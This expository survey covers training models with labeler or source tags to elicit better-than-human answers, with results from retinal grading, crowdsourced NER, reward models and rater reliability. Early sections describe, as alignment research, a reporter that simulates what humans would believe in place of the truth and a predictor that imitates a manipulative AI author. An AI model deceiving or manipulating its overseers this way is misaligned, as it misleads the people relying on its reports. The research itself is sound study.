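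They also suggest attaching the date and web address to every training document, which would work like a source tag. A user could then ask for a document from a trusted site in some future year. Their informal tests suggest that dates outside the training range may not work as intended. A version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper excerpts to be fake when they were dated after 2022, but not consistently. For example, it might judge an article fake when dated 2050 but genuine when dated 2100. Given the Alignment Research Center's objection to untrained values of n, one would expect this kind of erratic behavior.

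Asking for exceptional work changes who the author is likely to be. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a very strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would have been outstanding humans, but by 2022 at least one of them was almost certainly a computer. Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that AI systems write 1% of all documents on a subject, and that one AI document in a thousand reaches a certain standard, compared with one human document in a million. The odds that a document of that standard comes from an AI are

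(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 10,

or a probability of about 91%. A tag that stands for a labeler better than any human sets a standard of this kind.

An AI's answers might be correct, but Hubinger and colleagues worry about a student that predicts an AI with harmful aims, one that would write to manipulate the reader. The student would not have to be very capable, since even a rough guess at such a text could do damage. A yes/no label leaves much less room for manipulation than an essay, though it can still be false.

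Their most cautious remedy is to ask for less by making a series of requests, each for something less likely than the last, and stopping when the results no longer improve. With a tag, this would mean raising its value in steps while measuring accuracy on questions with known answers. They expect careful prompting to produce, at most, what the best conceivable group of humans could. The developer can also describe the ideal labeler as human, for example a panel of specialists with a year for each question. That makes an AI author less likely, but it amounts to explicitly requesting the better-human rule.

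Describing the labeler as "always right" doesn't avoid the problem. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a prompt can supply only observations, not the facts behind them. A student that predicts text would take the description as somebody's claim about a source, and people say the same about plenty of unreliable sources. It is uncertain how far this applies to a student trained on tagged labels, because Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether heavily fine-tuned models still behave like predictors of text.

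### An observation that would separate the rules

A test has to use questions on which the evidence would mislead every labeler, and the experimenter has to know the right answers some other way. The Alignment Research Center describes two situations with identical video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which it is gone. The human simulator gives the same answer for both, while the direct translator gives different answers. The test is fair only if the student has information that distinguishes the situations, such as the planned actions.

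Different answers alone would prove little, because a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. The student has to answer correctly on enough pairs to rule out guessing.

The experimenter could also vary how visible the evidence is. In another of the center's examples, a thief raises the screen faster on each attempt, taking 1 second on the first and half a second on the second, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator's answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth. The human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts, but reports that the diamond is safe on the tenth. If a student's accuracy under the ideal-labeler tag fell sharply at the point where people can no longer see the evidence, that would point strongly to the better-human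 rule. If its answers varied with no relation to visibility, that would suggest that the student had not learned a meaning for the tag value.

Passing would be harder to interpret than failing. The experimenter who knows the right answers is also human, so a student could pass by simulating someone with the experimenter's knowledge. Such a student would know more than the labelers in its data, but not necessarily more than people do. Researchers have examined the preliminary question of whether students keep the truth separate from a labeler's mistakes at all, using models fine-tuned to answer correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob".

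A more decisive test would use a student whose knowledge came from measurements rather than people. Developers could first train it to predict laboratory results on proteins, then train it on tagged guesses by biologists of varying skill, and compare its answers under the ideal-labeler tag with new laboratory results. If it gave right answers that no biologist could have reached, it would be hard to argue that it was only simulating a better biologist. Games allow a similar comparison at much lower cost, because who wins doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the moves.

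## Experiments with human annotators and a known right answer

Researchers can test parts of the method with human annotators on tasks where experts can settle the answer. In a typical experiment, a student learns from many people's labels, each tagged with the person who gave it, and the researchers compare the student's answers with those of experts. This can show whether the tags bring the student closer to expert judgment, but not whether it follows the truth-first rule or the better-human rule.

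### One output for each doctor

Guan and colleagues trained their network to grade photographs of the retina on a five-step scale for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded an image twice gave it the same grade only 70.7% of the time.

A pool of 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded the 126,522 training images. Each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images got a separate output layer, and the rest shared a 31st. Training on an image didn't change the output layers of doctors who hadn't graded it. Three retinal specialists graded all 3,547 test images and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Guan and colleagues kept these specialists' grades out of the training data, so the test compared the student's grades with those of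 people more expert than its labelers.

The table gives the percentage of test images that the student graded wrongly, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training and test-time setting | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Pooled student, doctors' average grade | 23.83 |
| Pooled student, grades cleaned by EM | 23.74 |
| One output per doctor, equal weights | 21.86 |
| One output per doctor, one learned weight for each | 20.58 |
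| One output per doctor, weights that vary with the image | 20.63 |

The best blend graded about 115 more test images correctly than the pooled student. About 60% of that gain came from the separate outputs and the rest from the learned weights. Cleaning the grades with Dawid-Skene-style EM helped very little. Guan and colleagues also added a single confusion matrix for all doctors, estimated by treating the average grade as the truth, but this raised the error of the equal-weights version from 21.86% to 22.76%.

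Equal weights would bring no gain with unlimited data, so the improvement from separate outputs must come from learning more from limited data. Another result from the same experiments supports this. Clinics often need to know only whether a patient's disease is at least moderate. A pooled student answered that question better when it trained on all five grades than when it trained on yes/no labels, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.971 instead of 0.956. More detailed training targets helped even without information about who gave them, so part of the benefit of tagging doctors may have little to do with knowing which doctors are reliable.

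To learn the weights, Guan and colleagues froze the 31 outputs. For each training image, they combined the predictions for the doctors who had not graded it, then adjusted the weights to bring the combination closer to the grades the image had received. This requires no expert labels. However, a doctor's weight increases when the predictions for that doctor help match colleagues' grades, which is a good guide to accuracy only if the colleagues are mostly right. In the running example, B and C always agree, so they would get nearly all the weight, the same mistake as with EM.

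Weights that varied with the image did no better than fixed ones. Guan and colleagues suggest that varying the weights might help when the doctors' abilities differ more. The result is some evidence that the "perfect choice of labeler" score is hard to reach by learning from the labels alone. The best-labeler setting is untested here because all the published error rates are for blends.

### What the digit experiment measured

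The network that Guan and colleagues trained on corrupted digit labels had no source tags, since one random process produced all the errors. They did use it to estimate how many correct labels a set of noisy ones is worth. They measured the information that a label carries about the true digit in nats, a unit like the bit. With ten equally common digits, a correct label carries ln 10 = 2.3 nats. A label that is right 20% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine digits, carries 0.044 nats. So 60,000 such labels should be worth about

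60,000 × 0.044 / 2.3 ≈ 1,150

correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

The same calculation shows why systematic errors are different. Labels from a labeler who always swaps 4 and 9 still carry the full 2.3 nats, because anyone who knew about the swap could undo it. But a student that copies this labeler gets every 4 and 9 wrong, however many labels it sees.

### An expert made by averaging

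Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation*, created a tag value for an expert who had labeled nothing. Their task was named entity recognition, which means finding the names in a text and sorting them into types such as people and organizations. They trained on 5,985 sentences from news articles, labeled by 47 crowd workers. Each worker labeled about 6% of the sentences.

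Their student was built around BERT, a language model whose own parameters they kept fixed, with small trainable modules called adapters inside it. Each worker a had a learned vector e(a), and a shared matrix Θ turned that vector into the adapters' parameters:

V(a) = Θ · e(a).

Changing the tag therefore changes the network that reads the sentence. At test time, Zhang and colleagues set the expert's vector to the mean of the n workers' vectors:

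e(expert) = (1/n) · Σ e(a).

Since multiplying by Θ preserves averages, the adapters for this "expert" are simply the average of all the workers' adapters.

Zhang and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines the share of the student's names that are correct with the share of the true names that the student finds. The averaged expert scored 77.95, a pooled student 74.36, and a student trained on majority votes 75.28. The best rival method that used the workers' identities scored 76.79. The averaged expert's lead over that method may be smaller than it looks, because the two shares reported for the averaged expert give an F1 of about 77.2.

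The expert's vector is a consensus setting, not an extrapolation, even though nobody in the training data had it. Suppose skill corresponds to some direction among the vectors, and three workers are at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 along it. Their mean is 0.5, and no average of the three can exceed the best worker's 0.9. To extrapolate, a developer would first have to find out which direction represents skill, then go past the best worker, perhaps to 1.2.

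The mean can still give better answers than any single worker, for the same reason that a majority vote can. If each vector is the sum of a part common to all workers and a personal part, and the personal parts are unrelated, averaging 47 vectors shrinks the personal part to about one seventh of its typical size. But averaging preserves habits that most workers share, because those belong to the common part. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two of three workers labeled "World Cup" as an organization, while the expert labeled it miscellaneous. If most of the 47 workers would also label it an organization, using the mean would probably give that label too.

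Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) used the same averaged expert on a harder task in *Identifying Chinese Opinion Expressions with Extremely-Noisy Crowdsourcing Annotations*. Seventy students marked the words that expressed positive or negative opinions in Chinese social media posts about COVID-19. Their labels were poor, with an average F1 of 41.77 against the experts' labels. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the exact boundaries of the expression.

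| Training labels and test-time setting | F1 |
|---|---|
| Pooled student | 52.14 |
| Majority vote | 52.42 |
| Source tags, mean of all vectors | 53.86 |
| Source tags, mean of all vectors, with mixing during training | 54.59 |
| Best student label for each sentence, chosen by an expert | 54.24 |
| Experts' own labels | 57.08 |

The mixing was meant to address the student seeing only individual vectors in training but having to predict labels for a mean vector at test time. When two people had labeled the same sentence, Zhang and colleagues also trained the student on a random mixture of those two people's vectors, with the two labels weighted in the same proportions. This improved the averaged expert slightly but made the student slightly worse at predicting individuals. Mixing teaches the student about points between its labelers, so it doesn't help with a tag for someone better than all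 of them.

For the expert-chosen labels, an expert picked the best of three to five answers for each sentence, which is close to the perfect choice of labeler in the running example. A student trained on these labels still scored 2.84 points below one trained on the experts' own labels. Some of that gap probably comes from sentences that none of the available annotators labeled correctly.

### Adding a few expert labels

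There was no test with only a few expert labels for the opinion task. Zhang and colleagues ran one for named entities, treating the expert as one more labeler with a separate vector, which the student learned from the expert's labels. The table gives the F1 scores as the share of sentences with expert labels increases.

| Sentences with expert labels | Expert labels only | Pooled student | Expert as a separate source |
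|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.36 | 77.95 (mean of workers) |
| 1% | 72.35 | 74.95 | 80.97 |
| 5% | 79.33 | 75.94 | 84.29 |
| 25% | 83.31 | 78.78 | 86.31 |
| 100% | 89.52 | 84.42 | 90.06 |

One percent is about 60 sentences. Adding them to the pool raised the pooled student's score by 0.6 points, since 60 expert labels make little difference among nearly 17,000 others. Giving the expert a separate tag raised the score to 3 points above the averaged expert's. Training on about 300 expert sentences plus the workers' labels worked better than training on about 1,500 expert sentences alone. The 1% result is somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues chose the most informative sentences for the three smaller shares.

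These are the best results for source tags in this group of experiments, and they come from the best-labeler setting. The expert's tag had training examples, and the test measured agreement with the same kind of expert.

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The mean of the workers' vectors lay almost exactly where the expert's learned vector ended up when every sentence had an expert label, which they took as a sign that the averaged expert was a very good estimate. But F1 was 77.95 with the averaged expert and 90.06 with expert labels on every sentence. Closeness in the plot is weak evidence that the two would give similar answers, because the expert labels also changed the rest of the student and a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other dimensions.

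Tagging also protected the student from bad workers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the ten least accurate workers, the pooled student gained 2.4 points and the averaged expert only 0.3.

### When the labeler also writes the question

A source tag can raise accuracy without helping the student tell correct labels from incorrect ones. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three collections of language questions in which crowd workers wrote the questions and also supplied the answers. They trained BERT with and without a worker's identifier at the start of each question. The identifier raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that increase could easily have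 been chance.

The likely explanation is that writers have habits. If one tends to use negative words in false statements, a student that knows who wrote a statement can take such a word as a clue that it is false. Students could often recognize the writer from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, they identified the five most productive writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91.

What the student learned about these writers did not always apply to new ones. Geva and colleagues repeatedly held out all the questions by five less productive writers and compared the results with random splits of the same size. Accuracy fell by 12 to 23 percentage points each time on OpenBookQA, but on the other two collections it fell in some cases and rose in others. They also held out the most productive writers one at a time. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, moving a small share of the held-out writer's questions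 into the training data raised accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 points, so those questions were not simply harder than the others.

The drop on OpenBookQA probably overstates the difficulty of answering for an ideal labeler, who would also be new to the student but would only answer questions, not write them. *You Are What You Annotate* is a closer match because its labelers judged texts that other people had written. The form of the tag also mattered in its results. On one set of sentiment labels, putting an identifier in the text reduced BERT's accuracy from 47.1% to 39.2%, while learned vectors for the labelers and their labeling habits raised it to 64.6%. For labelers absent from training, the vectors brought no real gain on any of five data sets, and on the sentiment labels they cut accuracy from 43.9% to 37.9%.

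### Matching a person and being right

The accuracies in *You Are What You Annotate* measure agreement with each labeler's own labels. That is reasonable for humor or sentiment, where people can disagree without anyone being wrong. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) likewise predicted how individuals would rate a text's toxicity or politeness. They added demographic information to each person's tag and measured how far each prediction was from that person's rating. Such scores measure how well a student learns its labelers, which the method needs, but not whether any setting of the tag gives correct answers.

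*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* takes imitation further with language models that produce both a label and an explanation. Four people had judged pairs of sentences and explained their decisions. After training a separate set of parameters on each person's answers, the researchers continued with pairs of answers to the same question. One answer in each pair, z⁺, came from the target person and the other, z⁻, from someone else. Training minimized

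−log σ(β · [r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)]),

where r(z) is how much this second stage has raised the log-probability of answer z, β is a constant, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the student comes to favor the target person's answer over the other one. Both answers count as valid, and the second is rejected only because it is less typical of the target.

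In the main test on whether one sentence follows from another, the two answers in each pair had the same label, so training mostly taught the student to imitate each person's way of explaining. Another language model then guessed which of the four people an output most resembled. For one of the two students tested, the share of correct guesses rose from 30.0% to 32.8% over this stage of training, where chance would give 25%. Over the same stage, the share of that student's labels that matched the target person's fell slightly, from 63.8% to 62.7%.

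None of these scores depends on whether the target person was right, so imitating that person helps find the truth only when the developer has some other reason to trust them.

### Quick and slow judgments

A person who takes longer over a question is, in effect, a better labeler of the same kind. Tagging each answer with the time spent on it would put labelers on a scale, like the series of increasingly careful labelers in the proposals to the Alignment Research Center. A developer could train a student on many quick answers and a few slow ones, then ask it to answer every question as a slow labeler would, or as someone who took longer than any labeler in the data.

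*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) addresses the first of these goals, predicting the judgments people reach after careful thought. The researchers collected judgments through a web app called ThinkAgain. According to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, participants answered estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and judged whether politicians' statements were true. In both domains, people answered better when they had more time to think and do research. The researchers compared several prediction methods, including collaborative filtering, which recommendation systems use to predict one person's choices from other people's.

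Ought, the research organization that ran the project with Evans, has a page called *Predicting Slow Judgments* that connects the project to a longer-term plan for training fast AI systems to predict human judgments that improve over time with AI help. The results fell short of that ambition. The project's slides, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (Evans and colleagues, 2018), have a subtitle about spending a million dollars cleverly and getting "no conference paper out of it". The study is therefore more useful as an experimental design than as evidence that a student can predict slow judgments.

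Collecting such data would be difficult because slow answers are expensive, and only those that differ from the quick ones teach the student what more time changes. If quick and slow answers agreed on 85% of questions, only 150 of every 1,000 slow answers would be informative, and those would be spread over many people and topics.

The slow answer may also depend on facts that appear in neither the question nor the quick answers. The project's code repository, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, gives the example of a blog's claim that the San Juan city council had voted unanimously to impeach its mayor. A reader can guess at once whether this is true, but most people would have to look it up to be sure. A student can't use the wording of the claim or other people's guesses to work out what the reader would find. It would have to know about the vote already or be able to look it up.

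## Reward models that are told who the rater is

Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between two chatbot replies, then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Researchers usually call these labelers raters. The doctors who graded retinas were all trying to find the same right answer, but two raters can disagree because they want different things from a reply.

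### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a reward and turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 makes it 73%, and a difference of 3 makes it 95%. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the probability, because it depends only on the difference.

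The usual method pools all the raters' choices and finds the rewards that make those choices most probable. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) show in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that if all the choices come from one rater who follows the formula, then with enough comparisons the reward is the logarithm of that rater's implicit preference distribution, plus a constant. This distribution gives more probability to outputs the rater likes more. With several raters, the pooled reward may not match what any of them wants.

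### Three ways to add a rater

The simplest way to add a rater is to multiply the reward difference by a reliability αₛ for rater s:

Pₛ(A over B) = σ(αₛ · [r(A) − r(B)]).

All raters share the reward r, and a rater's reliability, αₛ, measures how closely their choices follow it. A rater with a reliability of zero chooses at random, and one with a negative reliability tends to choose the worse output. Suppose output A's reward is 1 higher than output B's.

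| Reliability | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| −1 | 27% |

If these three raters label this pair equally often, A wins 59% of the time. A student trained on the pooled labels would fit that rate with a reward difference of 0.37 instead of 1.

A student that knows the reliabilities can do better. Suppose it knows that the rewards differ by 1 but not which output is ahead. A choice by rater s then multiplies the odds for the chosen output by e^αₛ. If the first rater chooses A and the other two choose B, the odds for A are

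e² × e^(−0.5) × e¹ ≈ 12,

or a probability of 92%, even though two of the three raters chose B. The third rater is usually wrong, so that rater's vote for B counts in favor of A.

Unlike a fixed confusion matrix, a positive reliability also means that the rater makes fewer mistakes as the reward difference grows.

The second way suits raters who give scores instead of choosing between outputs. Each rater gets a slope aₛ and an offset bₛ, so the predicted score for output A is aₛ · r(A) + bₛ. The offset measures how generous the rater is, and the slope measures how far apart the rater scores good and bad outputs. When two outputs from the same rater are compared, the offset cancels because it is added to both scores. The slope still multiplies the reward difference, as the reliability does.

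The third way gives each rater s a learned vector eₛ, like the annotator vectors used in classification, and makes it an input to the reward itself. The reward becomes r(A, eₛ), so two raters can agree about one pair of outputs and disagree about another.

These choices affect what a developer can gain by setting the tag at test time. With a reliability parameter α, changing the tag doesn't change which reply wins, because every positive α ranks the replies in the same order. This includes the very large α of an ideal rater, who always chooses the reply with the higher reward. The benefit has to come during training, when the reliabilities determine how much each rater's choices shape the shared reward r. This resembles the hidden-truth design, with r in place of the true answer. A learned vector is closer to the direct design, because changing it can change which reply wins. As in that design,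 it is uncertain how the model will behave with values it wasn't trained on.

### Learning whom to trust

Developers rarely know each rater's reliability beforehand. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) learns it together with the reward. Training raises a rater's reliability when their choices agree with the current reward. If their choices consistently disagree with it, their reliability falls below zero and the student starts to reverse their labels.

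The raters' choices alone don't determine the sign of the reward. Flipping the sign of the reward and of every rater's reliability leaves all the probabilities the same, just as agreement rates can't distinguish three mostly right labelers from three mostly wrong ones. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with a reward of zero for every output and equal trust in every rater. The first update then roughly fits the pooled choices of all raters, so the larger group determines the sign and later updates reinforce it.

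The method was tested on simulated raters with reliabilities of 1, 0 or −1. With three reliable raters and one reversed rater, the learned reward had the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, it had the wrong direction in all 200. When training started from large random rewards, the direction was right in only 36% of runs, even with reliable raters in the majority. In a larger test with ten raters, the method was right about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones.

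Hosseini and colleagues then used the rewards to train simulated robots. In one task with a robot arm, a single reversed rater among four kept the success rate of an ordinary pooled method near zero. Their method reached about 85%, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. A reversed rater could be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, a group of two reliable, two random and one reversed rater produced a score of 533, and replacing the reversed rater with a third random one lowered it to 263. The average gain from the reversed rater across four such swaps was only 98, and it had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

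These simulated raters all judged by the same true reward, so the experiments tested whether the method can detect unreliable raters but not how it handles people who want different things. The method also assumes that each rater is equally reliable on every subject.

Researchers have applied similar ideas to language models. *RE-PO* (2025) uses expectation-maximization to train the language model itself, giving more weight to labels that are probably correct. According to Hosseini and colleagues, reliability-aware preference learning (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2025) weights each judgment by its estimated reliability. This makes it closer to a quality tag than to a source tag. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues object that standard methods treat a pair that divides the raters just like one on which they all agree. Their method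 estimates the raters' reliability and a consensus preference. A consensus is a sensible target if the raters disagree because some are mistaken, but less so if they disagree about what they want.

A developer can also use raters' reliabilities to decide whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that the developer knows the reliabilities in advance. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) estimates them, accounts for what each rater charges per answer, and includes a case study on vaccine testing. Both papers model raters' choices as noisy.

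Under such a model, a less reliable rater can be more informative. A rater with a reliability of 20 would almost always choose A whether its reward is 0.5 or 5 higher than B's, and a perfectly reliable rater always would, so the perfect rater's choices show only which output is better. A rater with a reliability of 0.5 would choose A 56% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second, so repeated choices by this rater also show how large the difference is.

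### Fitting the scores of 1,394 people

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) tests the slope-and-offset approach on ratings from real people, using PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100. Raj first trained a reward model on everyone's preferences, then fitted a slope and offset for each of 1,394 raters without retraining the model.

Some raters had given only six scores, too few for a dependable fit. Raj therefore moved each rater's slope toward the population average, using the estimate

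ω · (rater's own slope) + (1 − ω) · (average slope), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters, and V is the variance of the error in the rater's own estimate. For example, if τ² is 1 and V is 3, ω is 0.25, so a rater with an estimated slope of 5 in a population averaging 3 gets a slope of 3.5. Offsets are adjusted the same way. The table shows the typical error in predicting scores that were not used in the fit.

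| Fit | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Reward model without adjustment | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate slope and offset for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate values, moved toward the average | 23.33 |

The last fit reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using one slope and offset for everyone, and by 9.66% on a collection of harm ratings. Raters' demographics could not replace knowing the individual rater. Of six demographic characteristics, only gender had a clear effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

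However, most of the gain on PRISM came from the offsets, which cancel out when two replies are compared. The model ranked 68.34% of pairs correctly both with and without the individual adjustments. Raj proves that this must happen whenever all the slopes are positive, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change the order of the scores. The adjustments can still affect training methods that use the size of a reward, but they can't help a developer choose the better of two replies for a given rater. They also increased the error for 28.1% of raters.

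A method that can reorder the replies might do better. Raj reports that P-GenRM, a competing method that groups users into prototypes at test time, predicted scores more accurately in the same kind of test.

The slopes also suggest that reversed raters are rare in practice. After the adjustment toward the average, only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope, and it was close to zero. The adjustment makes negative slopes rarer, so this doesn't rule out occasional reversed raters, but the simulated mixtures with one reversed rater in four look much harsher than PRISM.

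### Competence and taste

Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two raters who differ only in taste. Both compare coffees at random temperatures, but one likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee. The data don't record who made which choice, and the student learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them likes.

A simpler version with three drinks shows why. Suppose the two people contribute equally many choices and rank the drinks in opposite orders, with lukewarm coffee in the middle for both. Each drink then wins half its comparisons. The pooled fit gives all three the same reward, and a chatbot trained on it would not learn to avoid lukewarm coffee.

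Adding a reliability for each rater would make a shared reward model worse for raters whose tastes are in the minority. Suppose three raters prefer hot coffee and two prefer iced coffee. A reward that rises with temperature fits everyone's choices if the first group has positive reliability and the second has negative reliability. If Hosseini and colleagues' method followed the majority, as it did in their tests, it would treat the difference in taste as consistently bad judgment and count each choice of iced coffee as evidence that hot coffee is better.

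Giving each rater a learned vector avoids this, because the student can learn a separate reward for each group. But it can also make the opposite mistake. Take a rater who always prefers the longer reply. This person may like detail, or may wrongly assume that longer replies are more accurate. If Lₛ is the logarithm of this rater's odds of choosing A over B, two explanations fit equally well:

Lₛ = rₛ(A) − rₛ(B), or Lₛ = r(A) − r(B) + errorₛ(A, B).

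In the first, the rater has a personal reward rₛ and judges by it correctly. In the second, the rater shares the common reward r but makes systematic errors. Both predict the same probability for every choice, so no amount of data on who chose what can distinguish them.

Asking the same question twice helps distinguish carelessness from taste, because a careless rater will often give different answers, while someone with a settled taste will mostly give the same one. It doesn't help distinguish taste from systematic mistakes, which are just as stable. Raj reports that slopes on PRISM vary mainly because raters have different values, not because their ratings are noisy. That is a reason to be careful about reading a low slope as poor judgment, since the rater may care about things that the pooled reward measures badly.

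Separating raters' tastes is even harder without rater identities. Dumoulin and colleagues did it in the coffee example, but the same approach failed in a larger experiment with a language model, where one simulated rater preferred short sentences and another preferred long ones. The pooled student produced many medium-length sentences.

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on choices by real people, also without identifying the raters. The model blends four scoring components according to the recorded robot behavior it is judging. They then trained simulated robots on the resulting rewards and measured success with each task's own score, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste. On six movement tasks with choices from 100 people, the average score was 84.3, compared with 77.4 for a model with a single component. When the same number of comparisons came from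 only 10 people, the two models performed about equally.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the components capture different people's criteria. But their model isn't told who is choosing, so it makes one prediction for a pair of recordings even when two people disagree about that pair. It can learn that different criteria matter for different behavior, but not that one person prefers speed and another prefers stability on the same recording. Its advantage over the single-component model also grew when Yuan and colleagues reversed labels at random. With an extra 30% reversed, it kept 88% of its original score, while the single-component model kept 74%. Random reversals don't reflect differences in taste, so some of the advantage with larger groups may come from handling noise better.

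Questions with objective answers are a better way to separate competence from taste. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, includes 16,038 pairs of replies with human preferences, and 81,760 replies to 2,555 prompts with verifiable answers. Reward models are scored separately on how well they choose the replies people prefer and the correct ones.

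A developer could apply the same idea to individual raters. Pairs with one correct and one incorrect reply would measure each rater's competence, and pairs of equally correct replies would show what the rater likes. A rater who chose the correct reply 95% of the time but always preferred the longer of two equally correct replies would probably just like detail. But raters who recognize correct arithmetic may still misjudge medical advice. Developers most need help on questions whose answers nobody can verify, and they would have to infer a rater's competence on those from easier questions.

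### Whose reward to use

If raters differ only in competence, the reward model should predict the judgments of the rater who makes the fewest mistakes, or ideally of one who makes none. Differences in taste have no such ideal, because someone who likes iced coffee won't come to prefer hot coffee by thinking more carefully. Raj cites Conitzer and colleagues (2024), who argue that combining feedback from people who disagree is a problem for social choice, the study of how a group can reach a decision from its members' preferences.

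Setting a personal assistant to the user's own tag would reproduce the user's mistakes as well as their tastes. For example, someone with a serious symptom might prefer a reassuring reply because they don't realize it's wrong. A better setting would combine what the user wants with what a well-informed person knows. That would take two tags, one for the person whose wishes count and one for the quality of the judgment, and training data in which the two vary separately. The developer could collect choices from the same raters before and after giving them the relevant facts. If a preference disappeared once a rater knew the facts, it was probably a mistake.

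Many decisions, such as whether a chatbot should answer a dangerous question, can't be left to each user. In practice, the developer usually chooses one setting for everyone, and that choice may be hidden in technical details. In a pooled fit, raters who provide more labels have more influence. Under the majority rule of Hosseini and colleagues, the outcome can depend on who is recruited. If six raters prefer hot coffee and four prefer iced, the reward favors hot coffee, but replacing two of the hot-coffee drinkers with iced-coffee drinkers would reverse it. Raj's method moves its estimates for people who gave few ratings closest to the average. If those people come mostly from underrepresented groups, the method dilutes their views the most, so Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters.

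### Raters who change during their work

A rater's judgment may change during a day of comparisons, even though the rater's tag usually stays the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distressing material may shift what raters prefer. For instance, they suggest that strained raters may favor replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They give a plan for testing this hypothesis but present no data from raters. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, not from comparing chatbot replies.

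Their calculation shows how a small shift could matter. Suppose that raters make 20% of their choices under strain, and that strain raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of reply from 50% to 65%. The overall probability becomes 53%. In the Bradley–Terry formula this corresponds to an extra reward of

ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12.

Training a chatbot on that reward can then increase the effect. A common method subtracts a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original chatbot. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that if this training works ideally, the extra reward multiplies the odds of the favored reply by e^(0.12/λ), which is about 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

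Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. Tagging each rater wouldn't either, because the student would learn an average of that person's rested and strained choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for signs of strain in timestamps, breaks and the share of distressing prompts a rater has recently seen. A developer could add this information to the source tag and ask the student for the choices of a rested rater. Unlike an ideal-labeler tag, a rested-rater tag would have training examples, as long as the raters made some choices while rested.

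Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask "whose preferences, in what state, define alignment?" A rested rater isn't necessarily the better judge. Someone who has just read fifty messages from people in distress may be worn down, or may have learned what such people need to hear. Choices recorded at different hours can show that the rater's preferences changed, but not which preferences the chatbot should follow.

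## Language models trained with quality tags and with source tags

A language model trains on far more text than people could rate. Developers can instead tag each text with its source, or with a quality rating from an automatic scorer. Both kinds of tag are usually a few words in front of the text, but they fail in different cases.

### What each tag asks for

Suppose a scorer marks every training answer good or bad, and the mark becomes the tag. By Bayes' theorem, a student that has learned the data perfectly and has its tag set to "good" predicts

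p(y | x, good) ∝ p(y | x) · p(good | x, y).

The first factor is the pooled student's prediction, and the second is the chance that the scorer would approve answer y to question x. A source tag has the same form:

p(y | x, s) ∝ p(y | x) · p(s | x, y).

Here the second factor is the chance that such an answer came from source s. A quality tag therefore favors answers the scorer rates highly, and a source tag favors answers typical of the source, whether or not those answers are true.

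Take a scorer that confuses confidence with accuracy. It approves 90% of confident answers and 30% of hedged ones, whether or not they are right. On some question, 60% of the training answers are right, and the rest all make the same mistake. People who know the subject tend to add qualifications, so only 30% of the right answers sound confident, compared with 80% of the wrong ones. The scorer then approves 48% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones, and the share of approved answers that are right is

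(0.6 × 0.48) / (0.6 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.78) = 0.48.

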